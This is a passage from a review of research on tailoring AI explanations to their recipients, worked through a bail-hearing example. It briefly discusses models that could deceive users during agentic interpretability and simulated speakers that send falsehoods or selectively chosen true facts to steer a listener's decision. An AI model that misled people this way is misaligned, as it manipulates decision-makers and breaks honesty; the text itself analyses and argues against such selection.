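A system that advises the same judge for years can use what it learned about the judge in earlier cases. Spillner and colleagues propose a memory for a robot in which each fact has a score for how likely the user is to also believe it. A fact gets three stars if the user stated it, two if the user is known to have observed it, and one if it is a common fact that the user has agreed with before. When the user asks "why?", the robot searches the facts and rules behind its decision and reports the one with the least support.

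Suppose the owner knows that the cake is too big for the fridge but hasn't noticed how cold it is outside, and so expected to find the cake in the hallway. Nothing in their past dealings suggests that the owner knows the temperature on the patio, so the robot mentions the temperature. A robot that only reported the most specific rule it had applied would have mentioned the size of the cake instead.

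A judge may have been told many times that a bail system's risk figure combines missed hearings with new offences. The system's explanation can leave this out and begin with the outcome of the earlier arrest, which is new in this case.

It is hard to decide what counts as support. A rule can get a star because the robot once acted on it and the user did not object, but a busy judge's silence is weak evidence that the judge agreed or even noticed. Spillner and colleagues accept that several facts may lack support at once and that people change their minds. They report no experiment, and they warn that explanations of medical or legal problems may need to be complete, or the same for every user. A court could meet part of this concern by keeping a full explanation on file and using the memory only to decide what to present first.

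### Agentic interpretability

Large language models can keep track of what a user has said without a list of belief combinations or a table of stars. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) build a research programme on this ability in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. Interpretability is the study of why AI models behave as they do. Researchers usually examine a model's internal parts, which Kim and colleagues call inspective interpretability. In agentic interpretability, the model itself helps people understand it.

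Their definition has three parts. The model takes the initiative, for example by offering a clarification nobody asked for. The explanation develops over several turns. The model also builds a mental model of the user, an estimate of what they know and where they are confused, and uses it to help them form a better mental model of the AI. This estimate can be implicit, as when a chatbot remembers that someone has never heard of gravitational waves, or explicit, as when the system stores a map of what the user understands.

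Kim and colleagues argue that a model with no information about the user must either guess what they need or explain everything, which works only for simple ideas. They imagine, for example, a chess program that finds out which ideas a grandmaster almost grasps and sets puzzles just beyond their current understanding. In a bail case, a language model might ask the judge what they think the 18 per cent means. If the judge reads it as the chance of a violent crime, the model can explain that the figure also covers missed hearings before bringing up the arrest.

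Kim and colleagues acknowledge limits to their proposal. A conversation follows the user's questions and confusions, so it may miss important parts of the model's behaviour. The method also depends on a cooperative model. In 2025 they judged that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they wanted to use that period to catch up in understanding the models. They write that agentic interpretability may not be the right tool if a model successfully deceives its users, and they consider inspective methods a better fit for high-stakes, safety-critical uses. They suggest that researchers could question a model while altering its internal parts, so that a false account would conflict with the visible effects, but a judge cannot do this during a hearing.

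Evaluation is difficult too. The user's answers shape the explanation, so every conversation is different, and researchers cannot easily repeat one with a single thing changed. A conversation also leaves no fixed explanation for others to examine. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model write a summary at the end. In a court case, an appeal lawyer could then check that summary.

The language model that explains a risk estimate to a judge may not be the model that calculated it. Even if its explanation addresses the judge's confusion, someone has to check that it accurately describes how the other model works.

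### How well language models read their readers

To tailor an explanation, a language model has to infer what the reader knows and then adjust what it writes. A model can do one well and the other badly, so the benchmark *BASIS* (2026) scores a model's account of the user's beliefs separately from the solution it offers.

In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, questions from two academic test collections and asked it to rate the expertise of each question's writer on a five-level scale from novice to expert, or to answer "unknown". They ran every question five times. The model's answers scored 0.41 for one collection and 0.31 for the other on a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It answered "unknown" 28 per cent of the time for the first collection and 83 per cent for the second.

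No real user had asked these questions, so "unknown" was often the sensible reply. The test measured how stable the model's guesses were, not how accurate. When Cao and Huang had the model take a majority vote over several guesses, agreement on the first collection rose to 0.85, even though the model had no new information about the person. They also argue more broadly that the wording of a question is weak evidence of who is asking, because anyone can paste a technical question into a chatbot.

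Their system, PASSING, asked the user an average of 1.2 questions, and its estimates of expertise became almost three times as accurate. It had learned what to ask, and how, by practising on simulated users. The researchers gave each simulated user a map of the knowledge needed to answer a question and hid more of it for novices than for experts. Some simulated users would also refuse to answer badly phrased or demanding questions. A real judge, however, may hold false beliefs, whereas the simulated novices only lacked knowledge. Even so, asking the judge one question about what the 18 per cent measures would probably reveal more about what they know than their job title does.

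*ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested the adjustment on its own by telling the model who the reader was. GPT-4 answered 400 "why" questions for people with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. Other people then judged which level each answer suited. They picked the intended level about half the time, when guessing would give a third. For answers the researchers had collected from websites, covering 40 questions, readers picked the intended level 79 per cent of the time. They judged most of GPT-4's answers to be at high school level, whatever the intended audience.

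In a second study, readers judged the answers by their own needs and found GPT-4's about 20 per cent less suitable than the collected ones. GPT-4 is a 2023 model and newer models may do much better, but the study still shows why developers should test tailored explanations on the readers they are meant for. GPT-4's answers became longer and used more complex words as the intended level rose, but readers often could not tell the levels apart.

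More recent models also differ in which users they help most. *KnowSim* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) simulates a user whose knowledge changes during a conversation. It represents a topic as a network of ideas, some of which a person must grasp before others. A reply suits the user if its ideas are new to them, they have the background to understand it, and it doesn't introduce too much at once.

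Lee and colleagues checked the simulator against 705 conversations between people and AI assistants. When people's results differed clearly enough between two assistants or teaching strategies, the simulator ranked them in the same order 73 to 74 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. They then used it to compare nine language models. DeepSeek V4 taught simulated novices the most, while Gemini 3.1 Pro served advanced users best, so the best model on average may not suit a particular reader.

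The simulated user can be unaware of an idea, struggle with it, partly understand it or know it well, but has no state for being confidently wrong, so it would be hard to represent a judge who is wrongly sure that the earlier arrest led to a conviction. These studies also deal with knowledge, and a model that estimates a judge's knowledge correctly may still be wrong about the judge's priorities.

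### Traits or beliefs

A developer might hope to give each judge a personality questionnaire instead. Traits change slowly, so one set of answers could guide every later explanation.

*User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) gives little support to this hope. In the experiment, 149 people reviewed online comments that an AI system had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with LIME explanations that highlighted the words behind each label. The researchers compared participants' age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits with their engagement with the system, their perceived and actual understanding of it, and their trust in it. Very few of the characteristics mattered, and only age and openness were related to actual understanding. Even these two links need repeating, because eight characteristics and four outcomes make 32 comparisons,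 of which one or two would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

Need for cognition, the enjoyment of effortful thinking, looks more promising because it concerns reasoning directly. *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people decided on loans or job applications with AI advice. Some saw a feature attribution for the case, others a more general account of the model's rules. When the AI was wrong and its stated confidence was low, the feature attribution reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition but increased it among people with a high need.

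This result rests on 133 decisions and is only just statistically significant (p = .041). It would be striking if it held, since one might expect analytical people to benefit most from case-by-case detail. In their original analyses of the two experiments, Cau and Spano found that need for cognition did not affect accuracy in one and did not reduce over-reliance in the other. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reviews similarly mixed findings. One team found differences between people when they had to open the explanations themselves, but none when the explanations were always on the screen. The effect of the trait may therefore depend on details of the design, which makes it a poor basis for a general rule.

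Decision style has a similar problem. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and co-authors, 2025) surveyed 698 people about how they make decisions, such as by relying on reason, on intuition or on other people. Each participant imagined receiving an AI decision, such as a refused loan or a medical diagnosis, and ranked six kinds of explanation. The researchers conclude that preferences depend on both the person and the situation. Overall, people ranked a complete list of causes highest, ahead of the contrastive explanations that Miller's review would support. For a refused loan, however, they preferred to hear what would have changed the outcome or how they differed from a successful applicant. The study measured preferences among people receiving a decision, so it is weak evidence of what would help the person who has to make one.

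The participants' comments suggest that their rankings depended partly on existing beliefs about the task, which are more specific than a trait. About 19 per cent of participants explained their rankings by naming a particular fact, often one they already considered important. "Income matters," wrote one person about the loan. Such comments were less common for medical diagnoses, where people had fewer beliefs of their own to compare with the explanation. This fits Chen and colleagues' experiment on guessing incomes, in which two questions about the task identified the beliefs that affected agreement.

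Attitudes to AI can also be more informative than general traits. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), a four-item scale of attitudes to AI predicted how often people chose to use AI on a task, but need for cognition did not (p = .50). The study did not examine explanations, but in a conversation about a risk tool, a judge's general distrust of such tools may matter more than the judge's score for openness.

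Unlike a trait, a belief about the case can change within minutes. *Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) proposes that systems keep several explanations of a person's behaviour open and revise them as evidence arrives. In its example, an elderly person hesitates and does not mention their medication. They may believe they have already taken it, have forgotten it or be avoiding the subject, so the robot asks gently instead of recording that the patient is unreliable. The paper offers a framework and no experiment, but the example also applies in court. A judge who pauses at "release" may doubt the figure, know about a threat or fear a new offence more than the system's designers do. A system that had labelled the judge "cautious" would respond in the same way whatever the reason.

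Gena warns that such systems may read too much into behaviour, invade privacy and put too much confidence in their guesses, and asks that users be able to see and contest the guesses. Guesses about a user's beliefs about the case also have the advantage of being easier to contest than personality scores. A judge who reads "thinks the earlier arrest led to a conviction" in the system's notes can correct it at once, but would find it much harder to dispute a low score for openness.

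## Choosing what to say by its use to the recipient's decision

A system with accurate information about a judge's beliefs and concerns still has to choose which facts to mention, because a case file contains more than anyone can discuss in a short hearing. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, propose judging an explanation by how much it helps the recipient achieve their goals.

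In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and Bob, who lives nearby under a thatched roof, asks Alice why. In fact, the fire needed both the thatch and the drought. Bob considers four possibilities equally likely: the thatch alone caused it, the drought alone did, both were necessary, or either would have been enough. "Because the roof was thatched" and "because there was a drought" each rule out one possibility, so they are equally informative. But Bob is wondering whether to replace his roof, so the answer about the thatch is more useful to him.

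### From informing to helping

The account builds on the rational speech act framework, a family of mathematical models of conversation. The framework starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's idea that people cooperate when they talk, and so try to be truthful, relevant and brief. In these models, a speaker imagines how a listener would understand each possible message and chooses one accordingly.

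Rational models of communication usually score a message by how much probability it leads the listener to assign to the truth, whatever the truth is about. In *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021) point out that if a friend is about to step into a busy street, mentioning a passing cloud can be as informative by this measure as mentioning an oncoming car. They therefore score a message by how well the listener's next action turns out. Harding and colleagues adopt this score and add a rule about the meaning of "because", which has to name something that contributed to the outcome.

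In their formulas, w is one way the world might be, covering both what happened and what causes what. Prior(w) is the probability the recipient gives to w before the explanation. When the recipient hears a message m and takes it literally, they discard every possibility in which m is false:

P(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × [m is true in w].

The bracket equals 1 if m is true in w and 0 if it is not, and the sign ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. The recipient then chooses among actions. R(a, w) is the reward for taking action a when the world is w, and the recipient takes action a with probability

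π(a | m) ∝ exp(β × Σ P(w | m) × R(a, w)),

where Σ adds up over all the possibilities w, and exp is the exponential function. The sum is the reward the recipient expects from a. The number β measures how reliably they choose the best action. At 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the action that looks best.

The speaker knows the true state of the world, w*. The usefulness of a message is the average reward the recipient will actually get after hearing it:

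U(m) = Σ π(a | m) × R(a, w*),

this time adding up over the actions. The recipient chooses by their own beliefs, but the truth determines the score. Finally, the speaker chooses m with a probability proportional to exp(β′ × (U(m) − Cost(m))), where β′ measures how reliably the speaker picks the best message, and Cost(m) is the effort of producing and understanding it. To measure how good an explanation is, Harding and colleagues subtract the reward the recipient would have got without any explanation.

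In the fire example, replacing the roof always earns Bob 0. Keeping it earns him 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does. If β = 1 and Bob takes messages literally, he replaces the roof with a probability of 62 per cent when Alice says nothing, 73 per cent when she mentions the thatch and 58 per cent when she mentions the drought. Bob is therefore slightly worse off when Alice mentions the drought than when she says nothing, even though what she says is true.

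If Bob always took the action that looked best, neither answer would make any difference. He would replace the roof in all three cases, because thatch matters in three of his four original possibilities. Harding and colleagues assume perfect choosers in most of their examples, but this one works only if Bob sometimes chooses badly.

### Useful falsehoods

The speaker's formula does not require m to be true, and Sumers and colleagues simulated what can happen as a result. A simulated listener chose one of three coloured shapes and earned the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The speaker could send one message, such as "green is worth 2". A speaker that aimed only to inform always told the truth, and the listener earned 0.54 on average. A speaker that aimed to raise the listener's reward told the truth only 36 per cent of the time, and otherwise mostly exaggerated whatever favoured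 the better choices. With this speaker, the listener earned 1.28, but only 0.52 when it applied the same beliefs to other sets of shapes.

When this speaker considered all nine shapes at once, its messages were true 53 per cent of the time, and the listener averaged 0.95 across different sets. A version that always picked its best message sent only true ones, and the listener averaged 1.28. The falsehoods therefore came partly from considering only the immediate choice. A judge who hears an exaggerated reason in one case may apply it in the next, so a system should also take later cases into account.

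People also seem to value both truth and usefulness. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which participants who had to choose between the two gave up some of each. That may suit everyday conversation, but a court should not accept a small falsehood in return for a better ruling. The simplest fix is to exclude false messages before ranking the rest by usefulness.

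### Two judges and two facts

True statements can mislead too. Suppose a judge must decide whether to release or detain a man charged with assault after a bar fight. As before, release has an expected loss of p × H and detention one of (1 − p) × N, where p is the judge's estimate of the risk, H the loss from harm and N the loss from needless detention. These losses are the rewards in the formulas above with the sign reversed.

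Suppose the cautious judge has H = 10 and N = 2, the circumstance-minded judge has H = 5 and N = 5, and both initially put the risk at 30 per cent. The cautious judge detains, because the expected loss is 3.0 from release and 1.4 from detention. The circumstance-minded judge releases, because the expected loss is 1.5 from release and 3.5 from detention.

Now suppose the system has information that the man has been in treatment for his drinking since the fight. This fact alone would lower the risk to 12 per cent. The cautious judge would then release him, because the expected loss is 1.2 for release and 1.76 for detention. The circumstance-minded judge would release him even without this fact.

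Suppose instead that the man has threatened the other person in the fight since his arrest. This fact alone would raise the risk to 55 per cent. The circumstance-minded judge would then detain him, because the expected loss is 2.25 for detention and 2.75 for release. The cautious judge would have detained him anyway. If only one of the facts is true, the system can therefore mention it only to the judge whose decision depends on it and save the other judge's time.

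But both facts may be true. If they affect the risk independently, the combined risk is 28 per cent by Bayes' rule. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume they cancel out, which leaves the true risk at 30 per cent. The table shows each judge's decision and its expected cost at that risk.

| What the system mentions | The judge's estimate of the risk | Cautious judge | Circumstance-minded judge |
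|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 30% | Detains, 1.4 | Releases, 1.5 |
| Treatment only | 12% | Releases, 3.0 | Releases, 1.5 |
| Threat only | 55% | Detains, 1.4 | Detains, 3.5 |
| Both facts | 30% | Detains, 1.4 | Releases, 1.5 |

Suppose a system told each judge only the fact that would change their mind. It would tell the cautious judge about the treatment and the circumstance-minded judge about the threat. Both would have decided correctly if the system had said nothing. Instead, by their own standards, the cautious judge would lose 1.6 (3.0 − 1.4) and the circumstance-minded judge 2.0 (3.5 − 1.5).

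Neither judge would notice the loss. The cautious judge now believes the risk is 12 per cent, and so thinks the explanation has cut the expected loss from 1.76 to 1.2. So neither a judge's gratitude nor a changed ruling shows that an explanation was useful.

The same arithmetic gives a general rule. Let q be the risk given everything the system knows, and let t be the judge's threshold, N / (N + H). A judge makes the wrong decision only if t lies between their own estimate and q, and the loss is then

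(H + N) × |q − t|.

The cautious judge's threshold is 1/6, so the loss is 12 × (0.3 − 0.167) = 1.6. The circumstance-minded judge's threshold is 1/2, so the loss is 10 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 2.0.

The system must therefore assess a fact's usefulness against all the evidence it has, rather than against what the judge will believe after hearing that fact alone. Harding and colleagues' formula meets this condition because it scores the recipient's action in the true world, which they assume the speaker knows perfectly. A bail system can't be certain whether a defendant will do harm, so the closest substitute is its best estimate from all its evidence.

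Mentioning just one fact can still be right if the judge already knows the other. Suppose the prosecutor has told the circumstance-minded judge about the threat. This judge now puts the risk at 55 per cent and is about to detain. Hearing about the treatment brings the estimate back to 30 per cent and saves 2.0. The cautious judge would detain at either figure, so hearing about the treatment would not change that ruling.

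In the table, saying nothing scores as well as mentioning both facts, and it scores better once messages carry a penalty. But silence works only because the judges' first estimate happened to be right, and it stops working as soon as a lawyer mentions one of the facts. A judge who has heard both is better protected against this and can also explain the ruling more fully.

### What a recipient reads into an omission

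So far the judges have taken messages literally. In the full account, the recipient also asks why the speaker chose this message over another. Such a recipient, whom Harding and colleagues call the pragmatic listener, replaces the bracket in the first formula with the probability that the speaker would have sent m:

P(w | m) ∝ Prior(w) × P(speaker sends m | w).

An explanation can be useful even if it states nothing new. In another of their examples, Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows his lateness is one cause but wonders whether Charlie is also cross about a forgotten birthday. Alice has time to mention only one cause, and says "because you were late". Bob already knew that, but he can now infer that the birthday wasn't a cause, since Alice would otherwise have mentioned it. He apologises only for being late.

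The same inference makes one-sided selection worse. A judge who trusts the system to mention whatever matters most, and hears only about the treatment, may conclude that the file contains nothing like a threat. Their estimate could then fall below 12 per cent.

A judge who thinks the system is arguing for release may treat a weak reason for release as evidence against it. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) examines this with a task in which a speaker shows one stick from a sample as evidence of how long the sticks are. Weak evidence backfired only among participants who expected speakers to show the strongest evidence they had. To them, a stick that was only fairly long suggested that none of the others was longer. If the system gives the man's job as a reason for release, such a judge may decide that it has no stronger reason.

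Judges may also read less into a machine's omissions than into a person's. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) cites an experiment in which people read less into an ambiguous message when told that it came from ChatGPT. Because a system can't assume that every judge will interpret its omissions the same way, it should tell the judge how it chose which facts to mention.

### How personal circumstances enter

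Suppose the man has made the threat but is not in treatment, so the risk is 55 per cent and the circumstance-minded judge is about to detain him. The system also knows that his father is ill and depends on him for care. If learning this raises the judge's N from 5 to 8, the expected loss from detention is 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 while the expected loss from release is still 2.75, so the judge releases him. The judge's threshold for detention has risen from 50 to about 62 per cent, but the estimated risk has not changed.

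The judge's priorities need not have changed either. In Harding and colleagues' terms, the father's illness is part of w, and this judge's rewards already depended on whether anyone relies on the defendant, but the judge didn't know that someone did. The cautious judge gives such facts no weight, so N stays at 2 and the illness does not affect the ruling.

Raising N only approximates the father's loss, because N counts only when the man would have done no harm, while the father loses his carer whether or not the man would have. A more accurate formula adds a fixed loss C to detention, making it (1 − p) × N + C. With N back at 5, any C above 0.5 changes the ruling in this case. The choice of formula matters most when the risk is high. At a risk of 90 per cent, raising N from 5 to 8 adds only 0.3 to the expected loss from detention, although the father needs just as much care.

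Since the father's illness played no part in the predicted risk, the system should present it separately from the causes of its prediction.

### When the system has the priorities wrong

Suppose that the threat is the only relevant fact, so the true risk is 55 per cent, and that the system misclassifies the circumstance-minded judge as cautious. It leaves out the threat because a cautious judge would detain the man anyway. The judge therefore still puts the risk at 30 per cent and releases him. At the true risk, the expected loss from release is 2.75, compared with 2.25 from detention. Now suppose instead that the treatment is the only relevant fact, and that the system leaves it out because it misclassifies a cautious judge as circumstance-minded. The judge detains the man, with an expected loss of 1.76, compared with 1.2 from release.

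When a speaker doesn't know which decision the recipient faces, Harding and colleagues weight each possible decision by its probability. A system that is unsure of the recipient's priorities can weight those in the same way. If there is a chance c that the judge is circumstance-minded, mentioning the threat is worth c × 0.5. If the time and attention this takes are valued at 0.05, the system should mention the threat whenever c is above 10 per cent. It should leave out a serious fact only when it is nearly certain that the judge's decision does not depend on that fact.

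Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, suggest a more cautious approach for cases where it is unclear what the decision-maker values. They test how useful a piece of information is under a range of possible rewards and look at the worst case. For a choice between release and detention, this means checking every threshold. When both facts are true, mentioning only the treatment misleads any judge whose threshold is between 12 and 30 per cent, and mentioning only the threat misleads any judge whose threshold is between 30 and 55 per cent. Mentioning both misleads no judge who combines them correctly.

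A system that doesn't know a judge's priorities can help by giving the judge an accurate estimate of the risk. If it knows those priorities, it can also decide what to mention first and what to leave out.

### Tests with people

Harding and colleagues test their account against patterns that other researchers have found, and report no new experiment. *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on people. Fifty people each wrote directions to hidden treasure on 24 maps, producing 1,200 explanations. A language model turned each explanation into instructions for a simulated traveller that could see only its immediate surroundings. An explanation scored well if the traveller reached the treasure reliably, took a short path and rarely had to reinterpret the directions.

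The scores predicted how well real people did. Among 150 people who followed the directions, paths became about 3.7 steps shorter with each improvement in the explanations, from bad to medium to good. Another 50 people rated the higher-scoring explanations as more helpful, and shortness alone did not account for their ratings. But the simulated traveller failed with fifteen explanations that people rated highly, often because they gave long lists of exact steps. A system that tests its explanations on a simulated judge could make similar mistakes.

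Everyone in that study had the same goal and the same starting knowledge, whereas Das and colleagues varied what people knew. In their experiment, 114 people watched the readings of four simulated drones and clicked on any that became dangerous. A briefing before each round warned them of some of the coming problems. One assistant announced each problem in full, in order, until it ran out of time. The other used a model of what the person knew to choose its messages. It shortened warnings that the person could complete from the briefing, for example by saying "battery low" without the drone's number, and used the time saved to announce problems the briefing had left out.

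People with the second assistant caught 85.8 per cent of the problems, compared with 78.5 per cent for the others. Almost all the benefit came in rounds where the briefing covered few problems (86.0 against 74.5 per cent). The comparison somewhat favours the second assistant, because the first did not try to order its warnings by importance. Das and colleagues also caution that their model of the user was accurate by design, since they wrote the briefings themselves, whereas a real system would sometimes be wrong about what a person knows.

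After each round, the second assistant's users understood the situation no more accurately than the other users did. That matters little for someone whose task is to click in time, but a judge has to remember and defend the reasons for a ruling.

People may also choose messages differently from the models. In *The role of joint utility and pragmatic reasoning in cooperative communication* (Yun, Stacy and Gao, 2021), students gave one-word hints to guide a partner to an item on a grid. When the researchers moved a barrier so that another item became harder for the partner to reach, the students gave the best hint more often in the simpler rounds (91 per cent against 77), while a rational speech act model gave it less often. The students seemed to treat the task as shared and rule out items that it made more sense for them to reach themselves. The analysis included only 21 students, but the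 result is a reason to check such a model against real recipients before using it.

### Objections to explanation as help with a decision

People often ask "why?" without having a decision to make. Harding and colleagues reply that the decision can be very abstract. They suggest that a speaker who knows nothing specific about the decision imagine that the recipient wants to be able to change the outcome. In what they call the manipulation game, the recipient picks one factor to change and scores according to how often changing it would alter the outcome across the circumstances that might arise.

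Suppose a defendant missed a hearing because he works nights and the hearing was in the morning, and neither alone would have kept him away. If 90 per cent of hearings are in the morning and 20 per cent of defendants work nights, changing the shifts would alter the outcome 90 per cent of the time, and changing the hour of the hearing only 20 per cent. By default, the system should therefore mention the night work. This fits experiments in which people tend to cite the more unusual of two causes when both were necessary. But a judge can move a hearing and can't change a man's shifts, so once the system knows what the judge can change, it should choose which cause to mention on that basis instead.

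Harding and colleagues use a second version of the fire example to show why a speaker might explain rather than recommend an action. Alice doesn't know whether Bob wants to protect his house or let it burn for the insurance money, so she can't recommend anything, but "because the roof was thatched" is the more useful answer either way. An explanation can help even when the speaker doesn't know the recipient's goals, because the recipient can apply those goals to it. Similarly, a bail system that explains what drives the risk can help two judges who will rule differently.

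A third objection is that if usefulness is the test, anything useful could pass as an explanation. Critics made this complaint about the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's view that what is relevant to an explanation depends on the context. He cited a fatal road accident, which a doctor attributes to bleeding, a lawyer to the driver's negligence and a town planner to tall shrubs at the corner. Harding and colleagues reply that all of these are causes of the same death. Which one is best to mention depends on the audience's decision, but the facts determine what counts as a cause.

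Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed only from the case file and the prediction adds nothing for a perfectly rational person who already has both. This is close to Chen and colleagues' result. Such an explanation can still help a judge who has not had time to extract everything in the file. Harding and colleagues avoid the problem because their speaker knows things the recipient does not.

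However, their account takes the recipient's goals as given. By its standard, the answer about the thatch is an equally good explanation whether Bob wants to save his house or burn it down.

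## Giving the reasons a recipient cares about

Harding and colleagues' method for choosing what to say requires detailed estimates of the recipient's beliefs and goals. Lai and colleagues developed a simpler method, which emphasizes the parts of the AI system's existing explanation that the recipient considers relevant. They designed it for feature attributions and tested it on film reviews.

### Learning what a person finds relevant

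In their test, an AI system labels each film review positive or negative. LIME highlights the ten words that most affected the label, in blue if they pushed it towards "positive" and in red if towards "negative". The highlights often include words such as "this", "movie" and "is", which affected the model's output but don't indicate whether the reviewer liked the film.

The person first marks words in ten reviews. Lai and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. Some people picked any words they considered good signs of the reviewer's opinion, while others agreed or disagreed with each word LIME had highlighted. An algorithm chose the ten reviews so that their influential words also appeared in many other reviews, which makes each mark useful for more future cases.

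Ten reviews yield only about a hundred marks, so the person will never have marked most of the words in a new review. A small model therefore learns from the marks to predict whether this person would find a word relevant. It represents each word by 100 numbers, with similar numbers for words that people use in similar ways. For example, someone who marked "superb" would probably accept "excellent" too. The "disagree" marks proved unreliable because people tended to reject any word that went against the review's overall tone, so the researchers trained the model on the words people had accepted and a random selection of the others.

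When a new review arrives, LIME highlights ten words as before, and the system greys out the ones the small model predicts the person would find irrelevant. The AI's label stays the same.

A judge could similarly mark facts in ten old bail files. Since a file has far fewer kinds of fact than a language has words, the judge could also rank the kinds of fact directly, as Lai and colleagues suggest for loan officers. But the method assumes that a word is equally relevant wherever it appears, which is less plausible for case facts. An earlier arrest may matter to the cautious judge if it was for assault but not if it was for shoplifting.

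### Relevance, abnormality and changeability

Relevance is one of three selection goals that Lai and colleagues describe. A system that selects for relevance prioritizes the facts the recipient considers important to the task. For the cautious judge, this could be the earlier arrest, and for the judge who focuses on circumstances, the steady job. Relevance also depends on the task. Someone checking a bail tool for racial bias would want to see race and anything that could stand in for it, such as a postcode.

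Selecting for abnormality means prioritizing reasons the recipient would find surprising, which helps people find faults in a model or learn something new. In the burglary case, being 44 lowers the predicted risk three times as much as having a steady job. A judge who thinks age should hardly matter would find this abnormal, but a system that selected for relevance would grey out age. The two goals can therefore conflict, and abnormality matters more when the AI's answer is itself unexpected.

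The third goal, changeability, favours facts that somebody can change. It suits a rejected loan applicant, who can apply for credit less often but may not be able to earn much more. In court, nobody can change the defendant's age or record, but the judge can order a reminder before the next hearing. The system may still have no suitable fact to select, since a model that counts past missed hearings has no input for a future reminder. Lai and colleagues warn that selection cannot help when a model's inputs do not correspond to anything people can do.

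### Two experiments with film reviews

Lai and colleagues tested only selection for relevance. In both experiments, participants judged 20 reviews with the AI's help. The researchers had trained the AI on only 200 reviews so that it would make mistakes. It was right about 85 per cent of the time, but they chose the 20 reviews so that it mislabelled half of them.

The first experiment had 118 participants in three groups. One group saw all ten highlighted words. The other two marked words first, one by picking their own and the other by agreeing or disagreeing, and then saw highlights fitted to their marks. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = .09) or over-reliance (p = .06), and those who had picked their own words tended to do worst. Both groups that had marked words found the AI more useful and the work more mentally demanding. They also felt they understood the AI better,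 although the difference was borderline for those who had picked their own words.

The experiment was a weak test of accuracy because everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and two of these caused a large share of the mistakes. People who picked their own words also supplied far fewer, an average of 11 different words against 52 for those who reacted to the AI's highlights. The ten words most often picked this way were all positive, and the resulting models often greyed out "best" and "like". Even the models based on agreement and disagreement often greyed out "not" and "bad". A judge who has to list what matters in a bail case may likewise leave out many factors that they would recognise in a file.

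In the second experiment, none of the 161 participants marked any words. The researchers trained one model on the majority vote of the agree-or-disagree marks from the first experiment and greyed out the same words for everyone. Some participants judged the original 20 reviews, and others judged reviews drawn at random, again with half of the AI's labels wrong. The results for the random reviews were as follows.

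| | All ten words highlighted | Irrelevant words greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Agreement with the AI | 69.0% | 63.3% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong (over-reliance) | 44.4% | 31.5% |

Since half of the labels were wrong, these figures imply that people agreed with correct labels 93.6 per cent of the time without selection and 95.1 per cent with it. With selection, they rejected more of the AI's mistakes without becoming more suspicious of its correct answers, probably because many of the greyed-out words had pushed the model towards the wrong label. In reviews that the AI had labelled wrongly, selection raised the share of highlighted words that pointed to the right answer from 35.9 to 43.5 per cent.

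The gain would be smaller in ordinary use, where the AI makes fewer mistakes. If people had behaved the same way with an AI that was right 85.2 per cent of the time, their accuracy would have risen from about 88 to 91 per cent. Selection also brought no significant improvement on the original 20 reviews, so its benefit depends on the cases.

Comparing the experiments helps separate the effect of selection from the effect of being asked to mark words. Participants in the second experiment also felt they understood the AI better, so selection alone can produce that feeling. But they found the AI no more useful and the work no more demanding than people who saw every highlight. Those two effects in the first experiment probably came from marking words, which took effort and gave people some control over the AI's explanations. The two experiments used different groups of people, so a single experiment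 that varied both selection and marking would give firmer evidence.

Accuracy clearly improved only when everyone received the same selection. Explanations fitted to each person's own marks brought no clear gain, though they were tested only on the 20 unrepresentative reviews. The experiments therefore support removing what most people would dismiss as a reason, but provide little evidence about tailoring explanations to individuals. Nearly everyone agrees that the word "this" is not a sign of a good film, but our two judges disagree about whether a job is a reason for release, so a majority vote would overrule one of them.

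Lai and colleagues attribute the gain to their participants' good sense of what makes a review positive. Judges may have a less reliable sense of what predicts misconduct. The weaker judges in Angelova and colleagues' study, for example, gave too much weight to a missing telephone number. A system that learned from those judges what is relevant would emphasize the missing number in its explanation whenever it had affected the prediction.

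### Hiding reasons or greying them out

Participants in these experiments could still read the greyed-out words. A system could instead hide them, which would make the display cleaner but remove information about how the model works.

In the burglary case, the man's age accounts for 6 of the 12 percentage points by which his predicted risk falls below the average. If the system hides age because the circumstance-minded judge considers it irrelevant, the remaining scores explain only half of the difference. If the system leaves out the numbers too, the judge will probably conclude that the court record and the job account for the low risk, so the explanation is no longer faithful even though each remaining reason is accurate.

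Hiding a reason does more harm when the model shouldn't have relied on it. If the postcode had lowered the man's risk score, a judge who thinks postcodes irrelevant would never find out, and the model would seem to reason much as the judge does. If the system greyed out the postcode instead, the judge could see that the model had used it and trust the score less. Lai and colleagues suggest that the greyed-out words in their experiments may have helped by showing people where the model's reasons differed from their own. If so, hiding the words would have removed part of the benefit, but they did not test this.

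They also describe a third design, which leaves the original explanation intact and emphasizes the relevant parts. They recommend it where faithfulness is critical. It suits a court because the judge may have to defend the ruling on appeal. If the full list is too long for a hearing, the system could group the less relevant facts in one line, such as "other facts, minus 6", which the judge could expand. The scores would still add up, and the judge would know that some details were left out.

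### Arguments built from a person's weights

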